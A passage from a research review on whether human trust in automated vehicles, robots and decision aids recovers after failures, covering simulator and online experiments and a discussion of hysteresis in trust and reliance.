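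Good early experience cannot be the whole explanation. Mishler's drivers saw three faultless drives before the failure and still did not regain their earlier trust. Ebinger and colleagues' early group reportedly regained theirs after only two minutes with what they believed was a new version before the failure. The late and early groups in that experiment also lost about the same share of their trust, although the researchers had expected longer experience to reduce the loss. The severity of the failure fits the results a little better than its timing, since the clearest recovery followed the mildest failure. But these experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

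### Requests to take over

A car issues a take-over request when it detects that it is reaching the limits of what it can do. It is handing control back as its designers intended, so the request is not strictly a failure. Drivers may still see it as one, particularly when they hear only three beeps. Mishler suggests that people who do not know the car's limits may take the request as a sign that something has gone wrong.

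Trust usually dips after a take-over request. In *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust*, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2015) studied 80 German and Chinese drivers in a simulator and found that the requests lowered trust only temporarily. Drivers of both nationalities trusted the system more after the session than before it. In the first German experiment with the stop on the hard shoulder, trust also dipped after an early take-over request and recovered by the next rating.

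Other researchers found no dip, but they did not measure trust at the right time to detect one. Gold, Körber and colleagues (2015), in *Trust in Automation – Before and After the Experience of Take-over Scenarios*, gave 72 people aged 19 to 79 a questionnaire before and after a drive with three take-overs. Trust was higher afterwards. Each take-over request could have lowered trust for a few minutes without affecting the second questionnaire, provided that the rest of the drive went well.

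Mishler uses this point to reconcile the results. The students in that experiment rated their trust immediately after their only request on the test drives, while Gold's participants had driven more and received more requests. The same may apply to *Why do I have to drive now?*, an experiment by Körber, Prasch and Bengler in which 40 drivers each experienced three take-overs. Half the drivers heard the reason for each request afterwards, but according to Mishler they trusted the system no more than the others did. If trust had already recovered by the time it was measured, the explanations may have had little left to repair.

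This reconciliation explains the drop in trust in Mishler's experiment better than it explains the incomplete recovery. Three drives after the request, trust was still below its level just before the request. Hergeth and colleagues' drivers and Gold's drivers ended above their starting level, which is easier to exceed than the level just before a request. These results don't contradict each other, because they compare final trust with different baselines.

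Repeated requests could have a more lasting effect. In the same German experiment, trust fell again after a second request near the end and had not recovered by the final rating, whether or not the car had malfunctioned earlier. In the group without a malfunction, it fell from 5.7 before the request to 5.1 just after it and was 5.0 at the end. But the final rating followed only one more stretch of automated driving and used a longer version of the questionnaire. Gold's participants trusted the automation more after three requests than they had at the start, so it is too early to conclude that repeated requests gradually reduce trust.

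### When every drive contains a failure

*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines failures separated by very short periods of good driving. The analysis covers 50 people who each completed four simulated drives of about five minutes. In every drive, the car began to follow the vehicle in front too closely. In two of the four, a message on the screen told the driver to brake.

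Participants rated twelve statements about automated driving before and after the session. Agreement that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 to 28 per cent, and that automated driving would be safer than driving themselves from 58 to 24 per cent. Trust fell substantially on eight of the twelve statements. For example, participants were less inclined to hand over the driving when tired or bored, or to turn their attention to something else.

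The warnings raised trust in the short term. On a seven-point scale, average trust after a drive in light traffic was 5.0 with a warning and 3.9 without one. In heavy traffic, the figures were 4.4 and 3.9. Mishler found no reliable difference of this kind, but each driver in that study saw only one version of the failure, and so could not compare a car that gave a warning with one that did not.

Nine of the twelve statements also appear in Manchon and colleagues' questionnaire, where average trust rose over the session. The obvious difference is how much good driving the drivers saw. In 35 minutes, Manchon's drivers saw the car mishandle one event, issue one take-over request and deal well with three other hazards. Correa-Jullian's drivers met a failure on every drive. They were right to trust the car less, but the experiment can't show how much trust they would have regained, because it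 included no period of reliable driving.

Studies that measure trust only before and after a session are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Payre (2022), *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, 38 people rode in a simulated car that had two failures. In one, the turn signals did not work, and in the other, ransomware (a program that locks a computer and demands money) took over a display. Trust fell after the failures, especially after the ransomware. In *Under pressure*, another simulator study with a ransomware attack and a screen failure, scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ before and after. General trust may never have fallen, or it may have fallen and recovered. Ratings taken between the failures and the end of the session would have shown which happened.

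### Outside the simulator

No published study appears to have exposed drivers to a failure on a test track or public road and then measured their trust repeatedly once the car was working again. All the recovery curves for automated driving come from simulators, and the longest, from Manchon and colleagues' early group, covers only a little over half an hour.

Some road and track studies come close to showing whether trust recovers. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) examined Tesla users' experiences and found that some still expressed trust after their car had failed to brake as they had reason to expect. Good earlier experiences contributed to this trust, as did the ease of taking over, since stepping in quickly reduces the danger from a mistake. The researchers suggest that taking over could restore trust after a momentary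 dip, but they did not measure this recovery because they did not follow trust over time.

The idea is still useful because it implies that recovery depends partly on the driver's own skill. A driver who has caught the car's mistake may conclude that they can handle the next one too, even if the car has not improved. Trust in the car and driver together could then recover faster than trust in the car alone. A questionnaire about only "the system" may mix the two kinds of trust.

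In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues had 17 people drive towards a roadworks zone on a test track four times, twice by hand and twice after a period of automation that ended with a take-over request. They studied how well people steered and responded after taking over, not whether trust came back. They point out that nobody knew how far simulator findings on such after-effects carry over to real driving, a doubt that also applies to simulator findings on trust.

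Researchers have also followed drivers for longer than an hour to see how attitudes change with repeated use. In one field test, 15 people made ten drives with a cruise control system that adjusts its speed to the traffic. In another study, eight people returned to a Swedish test track after a week. A similar study with one harmless, staged failure in the middle would fill much of the gap in evidence on whether trust recovers over longer periods.

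Driving simulators pose no real danger. Mishler's students sat at a table with a gaming steering wheel and a 27-inch monitor, and those who hit the roadworks went on to the next drive. A real collision, or even a real swerve at motorway speed, would frighten people far more. Their trust would probably fall further and take longer to return, but no driving experiment has tested this. However, weeks of smooth driving in a real car might also rebuild trust more effectively than ten minutes in front of a screen.

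Simulator sessions also leave out the days between drives. A driver whose car swerves on Monday has time to forget about it, brood on it, or read about other people's swerves before using the system again. The maker may also change the software in the meantime. Ebinger and colleagues told participants that each drive used a different version, which happens to resemble real ownership, since owners of modern cars often can't tell whether the system that failed last month is the one they are using today.

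Newer cars may complicate recovery further. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) considers vehicles that can also hold a conversation and remember a driver's preferences. After a driving failure, a few helpful conversations might make people willing to use the car again before its driving has improved. It is not yet known how long such effects last or what information would justify renewed trust. Because a friendly conversation about the route is not evidence that the car can stay in its lane, the paper recommends judging recovery by what drivers later choose to do with each of the car's abilities.

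Above all, participants in an experiment keep using the automation because the researcher has scheduled another drive. A car owner can switch the feature off permanently after the first bad swerve, and will then never experience the faultless drives that raised trust in the simulator.

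## Recovery with decision aids and robots when people keep seeing the results

In many experiments with robots and decision aids, participants have to keep using the system after it fails, and in most of these experiments they learn each time whether it was right. Trust should be most likely to recover on its own under these conditions. It recovered almost completely in one such experiment, partly in others and not at all in another.

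### Betting on a robot

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a fair coin toss, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). They call this score perceived reliability rather than trust because it measures only whether people expect the robot to succeed.

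Everyone placed the first bet after seeing only a description of the task and a photograph. Some participants then watched one of five failures, some watched one of those failures followed immediately by a success, and others watched only a success. Everyone then saw two more videos in which the robot succeeded, and nobody received an apology or an explanation.

| What the robot did in the first video | Average change in score |
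|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.4 |
| Froze for 15 seconds, then gave up | −2.5 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.7 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.7 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.2 |
| Put the bottle in the bin | +1.3 |

These averages are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.9 points. After correction for multiple tests, the evidence that the type of failure mattered fell just short of the researchers' threshold. The thermos failure probably did so little harm to trust because 42 per cent of participants thought the video showed a success.

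After the two later successes, 95 per cent of all participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3. The average score in every group was higher than at the first bet. One participant wrote that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved".

Trust therefore recovered fully when measured against the first-contact baseline, which people had formed from a photograph. Because the robot failed on its first attempt, this was also their level of trust just before the failure. But participants who saw only a failure in the first video still finished with lower trust than those whose first video ended in success (3.88 against 4.58).

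Violette and colleagues made this comparison in an exploratory test, which they had not registered in advance or included in their correction for false positives. The comparison group had also watched three successes instead of two, which may explain part of the gap, and many of its members had seen the robot fail before it succeeded. But 4.58 is close to the top of the scale, which could have hidden a larger difference.

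Just after the first video, the gap between the same two groups was 2.76 points. Two successes closed about three-quarters of it, or roughly half of the remaining gap per success if each closed the same share. That is close to the 43 per cent per trial in Lee and Moray's equation for the pasteurisation plant, although the scale's upper limit may have made recovery look faster than it was. Participants also had no money at stake in their final answer, because they placed only three real bets and the last success came after the third.

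### One wrong diagnosis

Recovery was much slower in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), in which 88 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and, if the operator agreed, carried out the repair. Operators could check the diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and flow rates. A warning light turned green after a correct repair and stayed red after a wrong one, so operators could easily see the result.

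The evidence on recovery comes from two groups of 22 operators, who worked for four half-hour blocks. In one group, the aid got the first fault wrong and the next 20 right. In the other, it made no mistakes until the end of the session. The aid then failed for both groups. They rated their trust on a 10-point scale before each block and at the end.

The early failure lowered trust sharply, and the drop was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust rose slowly over the next ten but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. Manzey and colleagues conclude that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. This number is approximate, because the last rating before the second failure came after only 15. The second failure reduced trust less than the first had.

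The researchers explain this pattern with two feedback loops. When the aid gives good advice, operators trust it more and check it less. If nothing goes wrong as a result, the lighter checking seems justified, and they check even less. A failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one, so trust falls quickly and returns slowly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already given this explanation in *Misuse of automation* in 2010, but they were reporting the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

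The trust ratings fit the account better than the checking does. Operators who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent in the other group. Neither figure changed reliably over the four blocks, so rising trust did not lead to less checking. Reichenbach and colleagues report that everyone had been told beforehand that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it, which may explain this. The extra care was useful, since across the whole experiment only 2 of the 44 operators who had seen an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

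Trust in people also seems to recover slowly after a failure. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues describe how trust drops after a failure and slowly builds up again over a number of correct recommendations. The pattern is the same for a human expert and an AI, but trust in the AI is lower throughout. A researcher who compared the two advisers only at the end could mistake this constant difference for trust that was lost in the failure and not regained. The finding fits Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan's earlier comparison of how trust in machines and in people falls.

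### A robot that was busy

In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. They needed the robot for some fires, so they could not stop working with it. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds. The 19 people in the control group saw only the message "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot had to help someone leave the building.

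In the control group, average trust on a 10-point scale fell from 8.1 to 4.3, then recovered about half of that loss to reach 6.2 by the end. The group that received the explanation lost nearly as much trust but finished at 7.9, almost exactly its level before the refusal.

Good work afterwards may have restored so little trust because the robot had refused to help rather than malfunctioned. Players without an explanation had reason to doubt its willingness to help, and seeing it put out another fire would not tell them why it had refused earlier. The experiment collected only four ratings after the drop, so we can't tell whether their trust would have kept rising.

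The two groups looked more alike on a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game. Scores fell from 70.6 to 64.2 without an explanation and from 72.2 to 66.4 with one. The two declines were nearly the same size, though only the first was statistically significant. The evidence that an explanation led to fuller recovery therefore comes mainly from the single question that players answered during the game.

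### When people see only some of the results

Recovery was also partial when people could judge only half of the system's answers. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) asked 300 people to identify shapes or animals with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time in the first ten trials, 20 per cent in the next ten and 80 per cent in the last ten.

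Participants received no feedback, but half the items were familiar, such as a rectangle or a horse, so they could tell whether the AI was right. The rest were invented shapes or obscure animals, for which they had to guess. Participants were more likely to accept the AI's answer about an unfamiliar item if it had just identified a familiar one correctly.

Sixty participants received no message before the AI improved, and they regained only part of their trust. One wrote that the AI "has to re-earn my trust". The final round had five familiar items, so they had few chances to notice the improvement. Another 60 read that the AI's underlying model had been updated. They saw the same performance but finished with more trust than they had before the errors.

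### Confidently wrong answers

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest case of trust failing to recover. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then learned the truth.

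For the first ten questions, the stated confidence was useful because it was generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the main experiment, the next five answers were all wrong, with a stated confidence of at least 70 per cent. For the last 45 questions, the stated confidence was useful again. People who had seen the five misleading answers bet about 5 cents on average afterwards, compared with about 7 cents for a group that had seen none.

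The researchers repeated the experiment with different numbers of misleading answers. The last column of the table shows the bets of the group that saw no misleading answers minus each group's bets.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Shortfall in the two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | – |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 0.4¢, then 0.4¢ |
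| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 0.7¢, then 0.9¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 1.2¢, then 1.5¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 1.1¢, then 1.3¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 1.0¢, then 1.0¢ |

The shortfall did not shrink in any group, although the effect of a single misleading answer was small enough to be due to chance. The paper's abstract describes a "very slow recovery", while its main text states that trust did not recover. These figures support the main text, at least for the length of the experiment. A session took less than seven minutes on average, so 45 questions gave people only about five minutes of further experience.

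People became somewhat better again at telling when to believe the AI. Among those who saw nine misleading answers, the share of correct decisions about the AI was 72 per cent up to question 40 and 84 per cent after it. But they still bet less than people the AI had never misled. Caution also lowered earnings, to about 4.0 cents per question after five misleading answers, compared with 5.2 cents in the group that saw none.

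Someone who was certain that an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents on that, so a small bet in this experiment does not necessarily mean a low opinion of the AI. The lasting drop in bets shows that people became less sure they could tell right answers from wrong ones, which is related to trust but not the same thing.

The 45 later questions also gave participants less reason to regain trust in the AI than a long run of good answers would have. Although the AI's confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy on these questions, it was right only 70 per cent of the time, so participants would typically have seen 13 or 14 more wrong answers. Its right answers came with a confidence between 45 and 85 per cent, while the earlier misleading answers had come with a confidence between 70 and 100 per cent. On average, only about 12 of the 45 later answers were both correct and given with at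 least 70 per cent confidence. Someone who had learned to doubt high confidence would therefore see evidence against that doubt on about one question in four, and never for a confidence above 85 per cent.

Doubt also spread from one subject to another. In another experiment, the AI answered both trivia and maths questions but gave confidently wrong answers to only one kind. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that kind and 0.5 cents on the other. By contrast, when Muir and Moray's operators distrusted one component of the plant, their distrust did not spread to an independent one. People probably treat an AI that answers both kinds of question more like one component than two.

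The result may be dated, because participants in 2023 had less experience with confident chatbots than people have now, and more experienced users might respond differently. A better model would not directly change the result, since the researchers scripted the AI's answers. No later experiment appears to have repeated the sequence with a current language model.

The closest recent studies either gave people no feedback or tested a form of repair instead of unaided recovery. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tracked people's reliance on language models that were always right, always wrong or right half the time. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the one that was always right. People who never discover a failure don't lose trust because of it, so there is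 no recovery to measure. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) looked at chatbots that repair trust by correcting their own mistakes. Some users' trust still stayed below its level before the error.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What people saw afterwards | Measure | Back to the level before the failure? | Level with the comparison group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violette and colleagues | 2 successes | Robot or coin, with confidence | Yes | No, but the gap shrank by about three-quarters |
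| Manzey and colleagues | 15 correct diagnoses by the last rating | Trust rating | Roughly | No |
| *When Robots Say No*, no explanation | About 10 minutes of teamwork | Trust rating | No, about half the loss remained | No such group |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | 45 answers, about 70 per cent of them right | Size of bet | No | No, and the gap did not shrink |

The number of later successes can't explain these differences, since recovery was fullest after only two and absent after about 30. Whether trust was measured by bets or ratings doesn't explain them either, because the best and the worst recovery were both measured by bets. Higher stakes did not prevent recovery. People risked $2 at a time on the robot and at most 10 cents on the AI's answers, although we can't learn much from such small sums about decisions with serious consequences.

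The studies disagree less when they use the same baseline. In all three experiments with a comparison group, people who had seen the failure ended with less trust than the comparison group. The experiments differed in how quickly that gap narrowed.

The most plausible explanation is that the later successes revealed more about the original failure in some cases than in others. The robot arm failed at a simple task in full view and then did the same task correctly twice. The spacecraft aid dealt with several kinds of fault, so a correct diagnosis of a blocked valve was weaker evidence that it would diagnose a faulty sensor correctly. The firefighting robot's later help did not explain why it had refused earlier, and few of the simulated AI's later answers showed that its high confidence had become a useful sign of accuracy.

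Two of the repair experiments support this idea. Trust recovered more fully when people received an explanation for the refusal or a message about a new model, even though the system behaved no differently. Both gave people a reason to think that the failure was a poor guide to how the system would perform later. Trust might also recover more fully in people who work out such a reason themselves. No experiment has yet kept the failure the same and varied only how relevant the later successes were.

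The timing of errors also matters, but it does not predict in which of these four studies trust recovered best. According to Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, early mistakes reduce trust in an AI system more than late ones, even if it is accurate afterwards. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that timing no longer has a significant effect when users have more control over how they use an algorithm's predictions. Yet the robot arm failed at the first opportunity and people soon bet on it again, whereas the simulated AI had ten ordinary questions before it failed.

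### People the average hides

These results are all averages, and some people's trust hardly responds to success. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), 130 people searched drone photographs for threats with help from an automated detector that was right in 62 to 70 per cent of cases. After each of 100 trials, they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

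The researchers described each person's trust with a formula:

Trust = (a + s × successes) / (a + s × successes + b + f × failures)

Here a and b stand for good and bad experience of automation before the experiment, and s and f are the weights the person gives to each success and failure. Chung and Yang then grouped participants by their average trust and by how well the formula fitted them.

The largest group, 91 "Bayesian decision makers", had fairly high trust that changed gradually with the evidence. They gave successes and failures similar weights, averaging 2.21 and 1.88. Another 14 people were "oscillators", whose trust swung so widely that the formula fitted them poorly. An oscillator's apparent recovery may depend on which trial the researcher looks at.

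The remaining 25 were disbelievers, who weighted a success at 0.43 and a failure at 6.48. The table applies the formula to each group's average values, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a detector that is right in 66 of its first 100 trials and then makes no more mistakes.

| | Before the first trial | After 100 trials | After 100 more, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 64 | 66 | 76 |
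| Disbelievers | 18 | 15 | 20 |

By this calculation, a typical disbeliever would need more than a thousand further successes to reach 50. The formula may not hold over such a long run, but it shows how little a short period of good performance can raise some people's trust.

The detector's errors were scattered at random over all 100 trials, so the experiment did not test recovery from a single failure. The disbelievers also started with little trust, so most of them had not lost it during the experiment. Still, they show how a few people could keep average trust low after a failure even if everyone else had recovered fully.

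Disbelievers checked the detector's advice themselves in 78 per cent of trials, compared with 51 per cent for Bayesian decision makers, and earned lower total scores. They also expected less benefit from automation before they started. Chung and Yang used this expectation and six other personal characteristics to predict each person's group, and were right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker would have been about as accurate, since 70 per cent of participants were, but it would never have identified a disbeliever.

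Other studies link such differences more directly to recovery. Chung and Yang describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a "confident" group of people in automated vehicles started with more trust than a "skeptical" group, lost it more slowly and regained more of it. In *When Robots Say No*, players' dislike of robots was unrelated to their trust before the game, but players who disliked robots more reported less trust afterwards.

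Even with the robot arm, some people may not have regained trust. Final scores varied more among people who had seen only a failure in the first video than among the others, which would happen if a minority had stayed doubtful. At the end, 16 of the 326 participants did not choose the robot with at least moderate confidence. If all 16 were among the 145 people who first saw only a failure, they would make up 11 per cent of that group.

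## Hysteresis: when the way back differs from the way down

In Lee and Moray's equation, operators' trust eventually settles at one level for each level of plant performance, whether performance rose or fell to reach it. With hysteresis, trust would settle at one of two levels, depending on which way performance had moved. Suppose an aid is now right 80 per cent of the time. People who had known it when it was right 95 per cent of the time would still trust it firmly, people who had known it at 60 per cent would still doubt it, and further experience would not bring the two groups together.

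A machine repaired to its old reliability regains its old level of trust if people use it for long enough, unless there is hysteresis. In that case, it may have to become clearly better than it was when people gave up on it. Some experiments seem to show hysteresis, but most of them have a simpler explanation.

### Magnets, thermostats and trust

The physicist James Ewing described the hysteresis of iron and steel in 1882. Iron becomes more magnetised as the magnetic field around it grows stronger. When the field drops back to zero, the iron stays partly magnetised, and only a field in the opposite direction removes the rest. The iron can therefore be in two different states at the same field strength, depending on what came before. On a graph of magnetisation against field strength, the way up and the way down form a closed loop.

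A thermostat is a simpler case. It might switch the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. At 20 degrees, the heating is on if the room was last below 19 and off if it was last above 21, and it stays that way for as long as the room stays at 20.

For trust, the system's reliability plays the role of the field or the temperature. Suppose reliability stays constant until trust stops changing. Without hysteresis, the level where trust settles depends only on the current reliability. With hysteresis, trust can settle at two or more levels over some range of reliability, depending on whether reliability rose or fell to its current value. Finding that trust depends on history is not enough to show hysteresis, because almost any measure of trust depends on history for a while.

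### Three patterns that resemble it

Lag is the easiest effect to mistake for hysteresis. Trust takes time to catch up with a change in reliability, so it is too high while a machine is getting worse and too low while it is getting better. If reliability then stays constant, the gap between trust and reliability closes, though this can take a long time. For example, two people might judge an aid by its average over their whole experience. Each has seen 40 answers, but 90 per cent of the first person's were right and only 60 per cent of the second's. Both then see 80 more answers from an aid that is right 75 per cent of the time. Their estimates are now 80 and 70 per cent. After a total of 360 such answers, the estimates are three points apart, and the difference keeps shrinking.

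Trust may also fall faster than it rises. Manzey and colleagues found that operators needed about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one, but trust can recover slowly and still recover fully. If the machine keeps making occasional errors, a strong reaction to errors lowers the level at which trust settles. It lowers that level equally whether the machine has improved or got worse, so trust still settles at only one level for each level of reliability.

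A residual loss after a single failure is closer to hysteresis, because trust settles at a lower level even though the machine is as reliable as before. The loss may be permanent, with trust lower at every level of reliability. If it is hysteresis instead, a long enough spell of very good performance would restore trust to the higher level, and a bad enough spell would lower it again.

### A test that separates them

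An experimenter could tell these patterns apart by lowering the automation's reliability in small steps and then raising it again for the same people, holding each step until their trust ratings stop changing. The experimenter would then measure the gap between each person's settled trust on the way down and on the way up, at the same reliability. Holding each step twice as long would show whether the gap is only a lag, and repeating the whole cycle would show whether it is permanent damage.

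| Pattern | Gap when each step lasts longer | Second trip down and up |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | Closes | A lag again, which closes again |
| Fall faster than rise | Closes, but more slowly on the way up | Same as the first trip |
| Residual loss | Remains after the first trip | Little or no gap, but trust is lower than at the start |
| Hysteresis | Remains | Same loop as before |

Such an experiment would also have to guard against first impressions. If people form an opinion of a machine in the first few minutes and keep it, those who started with a good machine will trust it more at every later level of reliability. This can look like hysteresis if one group sees reliability fall and another sees it rise. Having each person experience both directions prevents this confusion, because a fixed opinion is the same in both.

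People in the test also need to see whether the machine was right, or they can't know that its reliability has changed. A comparison group should use a machine of constant reliability for just as long, since trust may drift as people get bored or tired. The range of reliability must also be wide enough, as a small example shows.

### A user with two thresholds

Imagine a radiologist with an aid that marks suspicious spots on scans. She stops using it when she thinks its reliability has fallen below 70 per cent, and takes it up again only when she thinks it has risen above 85. Between those two figures, she carries on with whatever she was doing. Suppose, for simplicity, that her estimates are always right and that she still hears how the aid is doing when she isn't using it. (If she didn't, her estimate might never climb back to 85.)

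| Reliability of the aid | Does she use it? |
|---|---|
| 95% | Yes |
| 78% | Yes |
| 72% | Yes |
| 68% | No, she has just stopped |
| 72% | No |
| 78% | No |
| 84% | No |
| 88% | Yes, she has just started again |
| 78% | Yes |

At 78 per cent, both use and non-use are stable. If the aid stayed at 78 per cent for a year, she would use it all year or not at all, depending on whether it had more recently been above 85 or below 70. An observer who saw only that year might attribute the difference to her personality.

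Having two thresholds can be rational, because changing how one works takes effort. A radiologist with a single threshold at 78 per cent would drop the aid or take it up again whenever her estimate crossed that line. Risk may widen the gap between the thresholds. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker) reports that once trust has fallen, people take longer to re-engage automation when the stakes are high. But this finding concerns time, so it could equally reflect a longer lag.

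If the aid's reliability only varied between 72 and 84 per cent, she would never change her behaviour, and a researcher who tested only that range would conclude that she ignores reliability altogether. In a group of users with slightly different thresholds, the share using the aid would change gradually, even though each person switched all at once.

In this example, she estimates the aid's reliability at 78 per cent both times but acts differently, so the hysteresis is in her reliance and not in her opinion of the aid. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models this kind of repeated choice, with a preference for automatic or manual control that develops from one decision to the next. Most experiments on changing reliability have instead measured how much people say they trust the system, so they test for hysteresis in trust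 rather than in reliance.

### An aid that improves from useless to perfect

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested rising and falling reliability on separate groups. In an online task, 98 participants saw an image of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and decided which colour covered more of it. This was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An automated aid gave its answer beforehand. For 53 participants, the aid was right half the time in the first 50 trials and improved by ten percentage points every 50 trials until it was perfect. For the other 45, it started perfect and got worse by the same steps.

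Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten trials. They knew the aid's accuracy might change between blocks of trials, but not whether it would rise or fall. Nobody told them which answers were right.

Trust fell in both groups. It began to fall only after a while in the group whose aid was getting worse, but it fell steadily in the group whose aid was getting better. That second group had a perfect aid in the last 50 trials, yet their trust in it did not grow. People who started with a perfect aid came to trust it slightly more over their first 50 trials.

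The researchers suspected that an aid no better than chance had permanently damaged people's trust, so they tested 49 more people with an aid that started at 70 per cent reliability. It became perfect in the fourth block and stayed that way for the last 150 trials. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that an aid should be about 70 per cent reliable when people first receive it. That figure matches Wickens and Dixon's 2007 estimate of the reliability below which an aid brings no benefit.

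On the face of it, this is good evidence that the past matters. In the two groups whose aid improved, trust was no longer growing by the time the aid was perfect. It had risen in one group and fallen in the other, as we would expect if trust had settled at two different levels.

A more mundane explanation is that participants could hardly see the aid improve. Without feedback, they could only compare its answers with their own impression of the image. Someone who would be right 70 per cent of the time alone, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the aid's, would agree with an aid that guessed at random on 50 per cent of trials. They would agree with a perfect aid on 70 per cent, so even that aid would seem wrong on three images in ten. Each ten-point improvement in the aid's accuracy would add only four percentage points of agreement, or two trials in a block of 50, while chance alone typically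 shifts the number of agreements by three or four.

People seem to have trouble noticing such changes even in simpler conditions. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study of a robot that either succeeds or fails at each attempt, found that what people noticed differed from what the probabilities would predict. Rittenberg and colleagues' data are consistent with this, since trust followed reliability more closely when participants were more confident in their own judgement, possibly because they felt better able to tell when the aid was wrong.

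The researchers consider this explanation but give it little weight, because trust fell in the group whose aid got worse. Trust also fell in the other group, however, which weakens that argument. Some of the decline in both groups may have come from the tedium of three hundred nearly identical trials. Trust rose among those who started at 70 per cent, which counts against a general decline, but they took part in a separate experiment, and people were not randomly assigned to the two starting points. The people who started at 70 per cent also trusted the aid less in the first block than those whose aid was no better than chance, which is odd if a bad first block ruins trust.

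The design also makes it hard to compare the two directions at the same reliability. One group had a perfect aid in its first 50 trials and the other in its last 50, so the groups also differed by five blocks of practice and boredom when their aids were perfect. Only at 70 and 80 per cent did the two groups reach the same reliability within one block of each other. Because each person's aid only improved or only got worse, a difference between the groups could come from the direction of change or from the starting point. The experiment therefore shows that people can keep distrusting an aid that has become perfect, but it doesn't show that their trust has hysteresis.

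### The same experiment with feedback

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, removed the most obvious weakness by telling people the right answer after every trial. Eighty participants recruited online did the same colour task, again in six blocks of 50 trials, with an aid that either improved from 50 to 100 per cent or declined from 100 to 50.

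Trust stayed roughly constant in both groups from the first block to the last, although the researchers had expected it to follow the aid's reliability, which everyone could now see. Trust was higher throughout among people who had started with the perfect aid. At 70 or 80 per cent reliability, people whose aid had got worse therefore trusted it more than people whose aid had got better, as hysteresis predicts.

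But the two groups were just as far apart at the ends of the range. In a strong enough field, iron reaches the same magnetisation whatever its history, so the two sides of its loop meet. Here, one group did not gain trust when the aid became perfect, and the other did not lose it when the aid was wrong on half of all trials. It is simpler to call this a first impression that lasted for 300 trials. To call it hysteresis, one would have to place the thresholds outside the range, but no aid can be more than 100 per cent reliable, and at 50 per cent it is already useless for choosing between two colours.

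The difference between the groups may also be less certain than it looks. Its statistical test has 452 degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how many independent observations there are. A comparison of two groups totaling 80 people would normally have 78. The analysis may have treated repeated ratings by the same person as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look more significant.

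Average trust can stay flat even when individuals' trust changes. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes some people whose trust stayed low even after the automation had worked reliably, some whose trust stayed high throughout, and others whose trust fell sharply during a bad period and grew again afterwards.

Participants were also more accurate when the aid was more reliable, so they must have followed its advice at least some of the time, whatever they said about it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured that dependence directly in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*.

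### Different beginnings, same reliability afterwards

The best evidence on whether the gap closes comes from experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, reanalysed in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024). Students classified ships on a map with the help of an automated adviser. After every ship, they learned whether the adviser had been right and answered "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" Their answers measure perceived reliability, which is only one component of trust.

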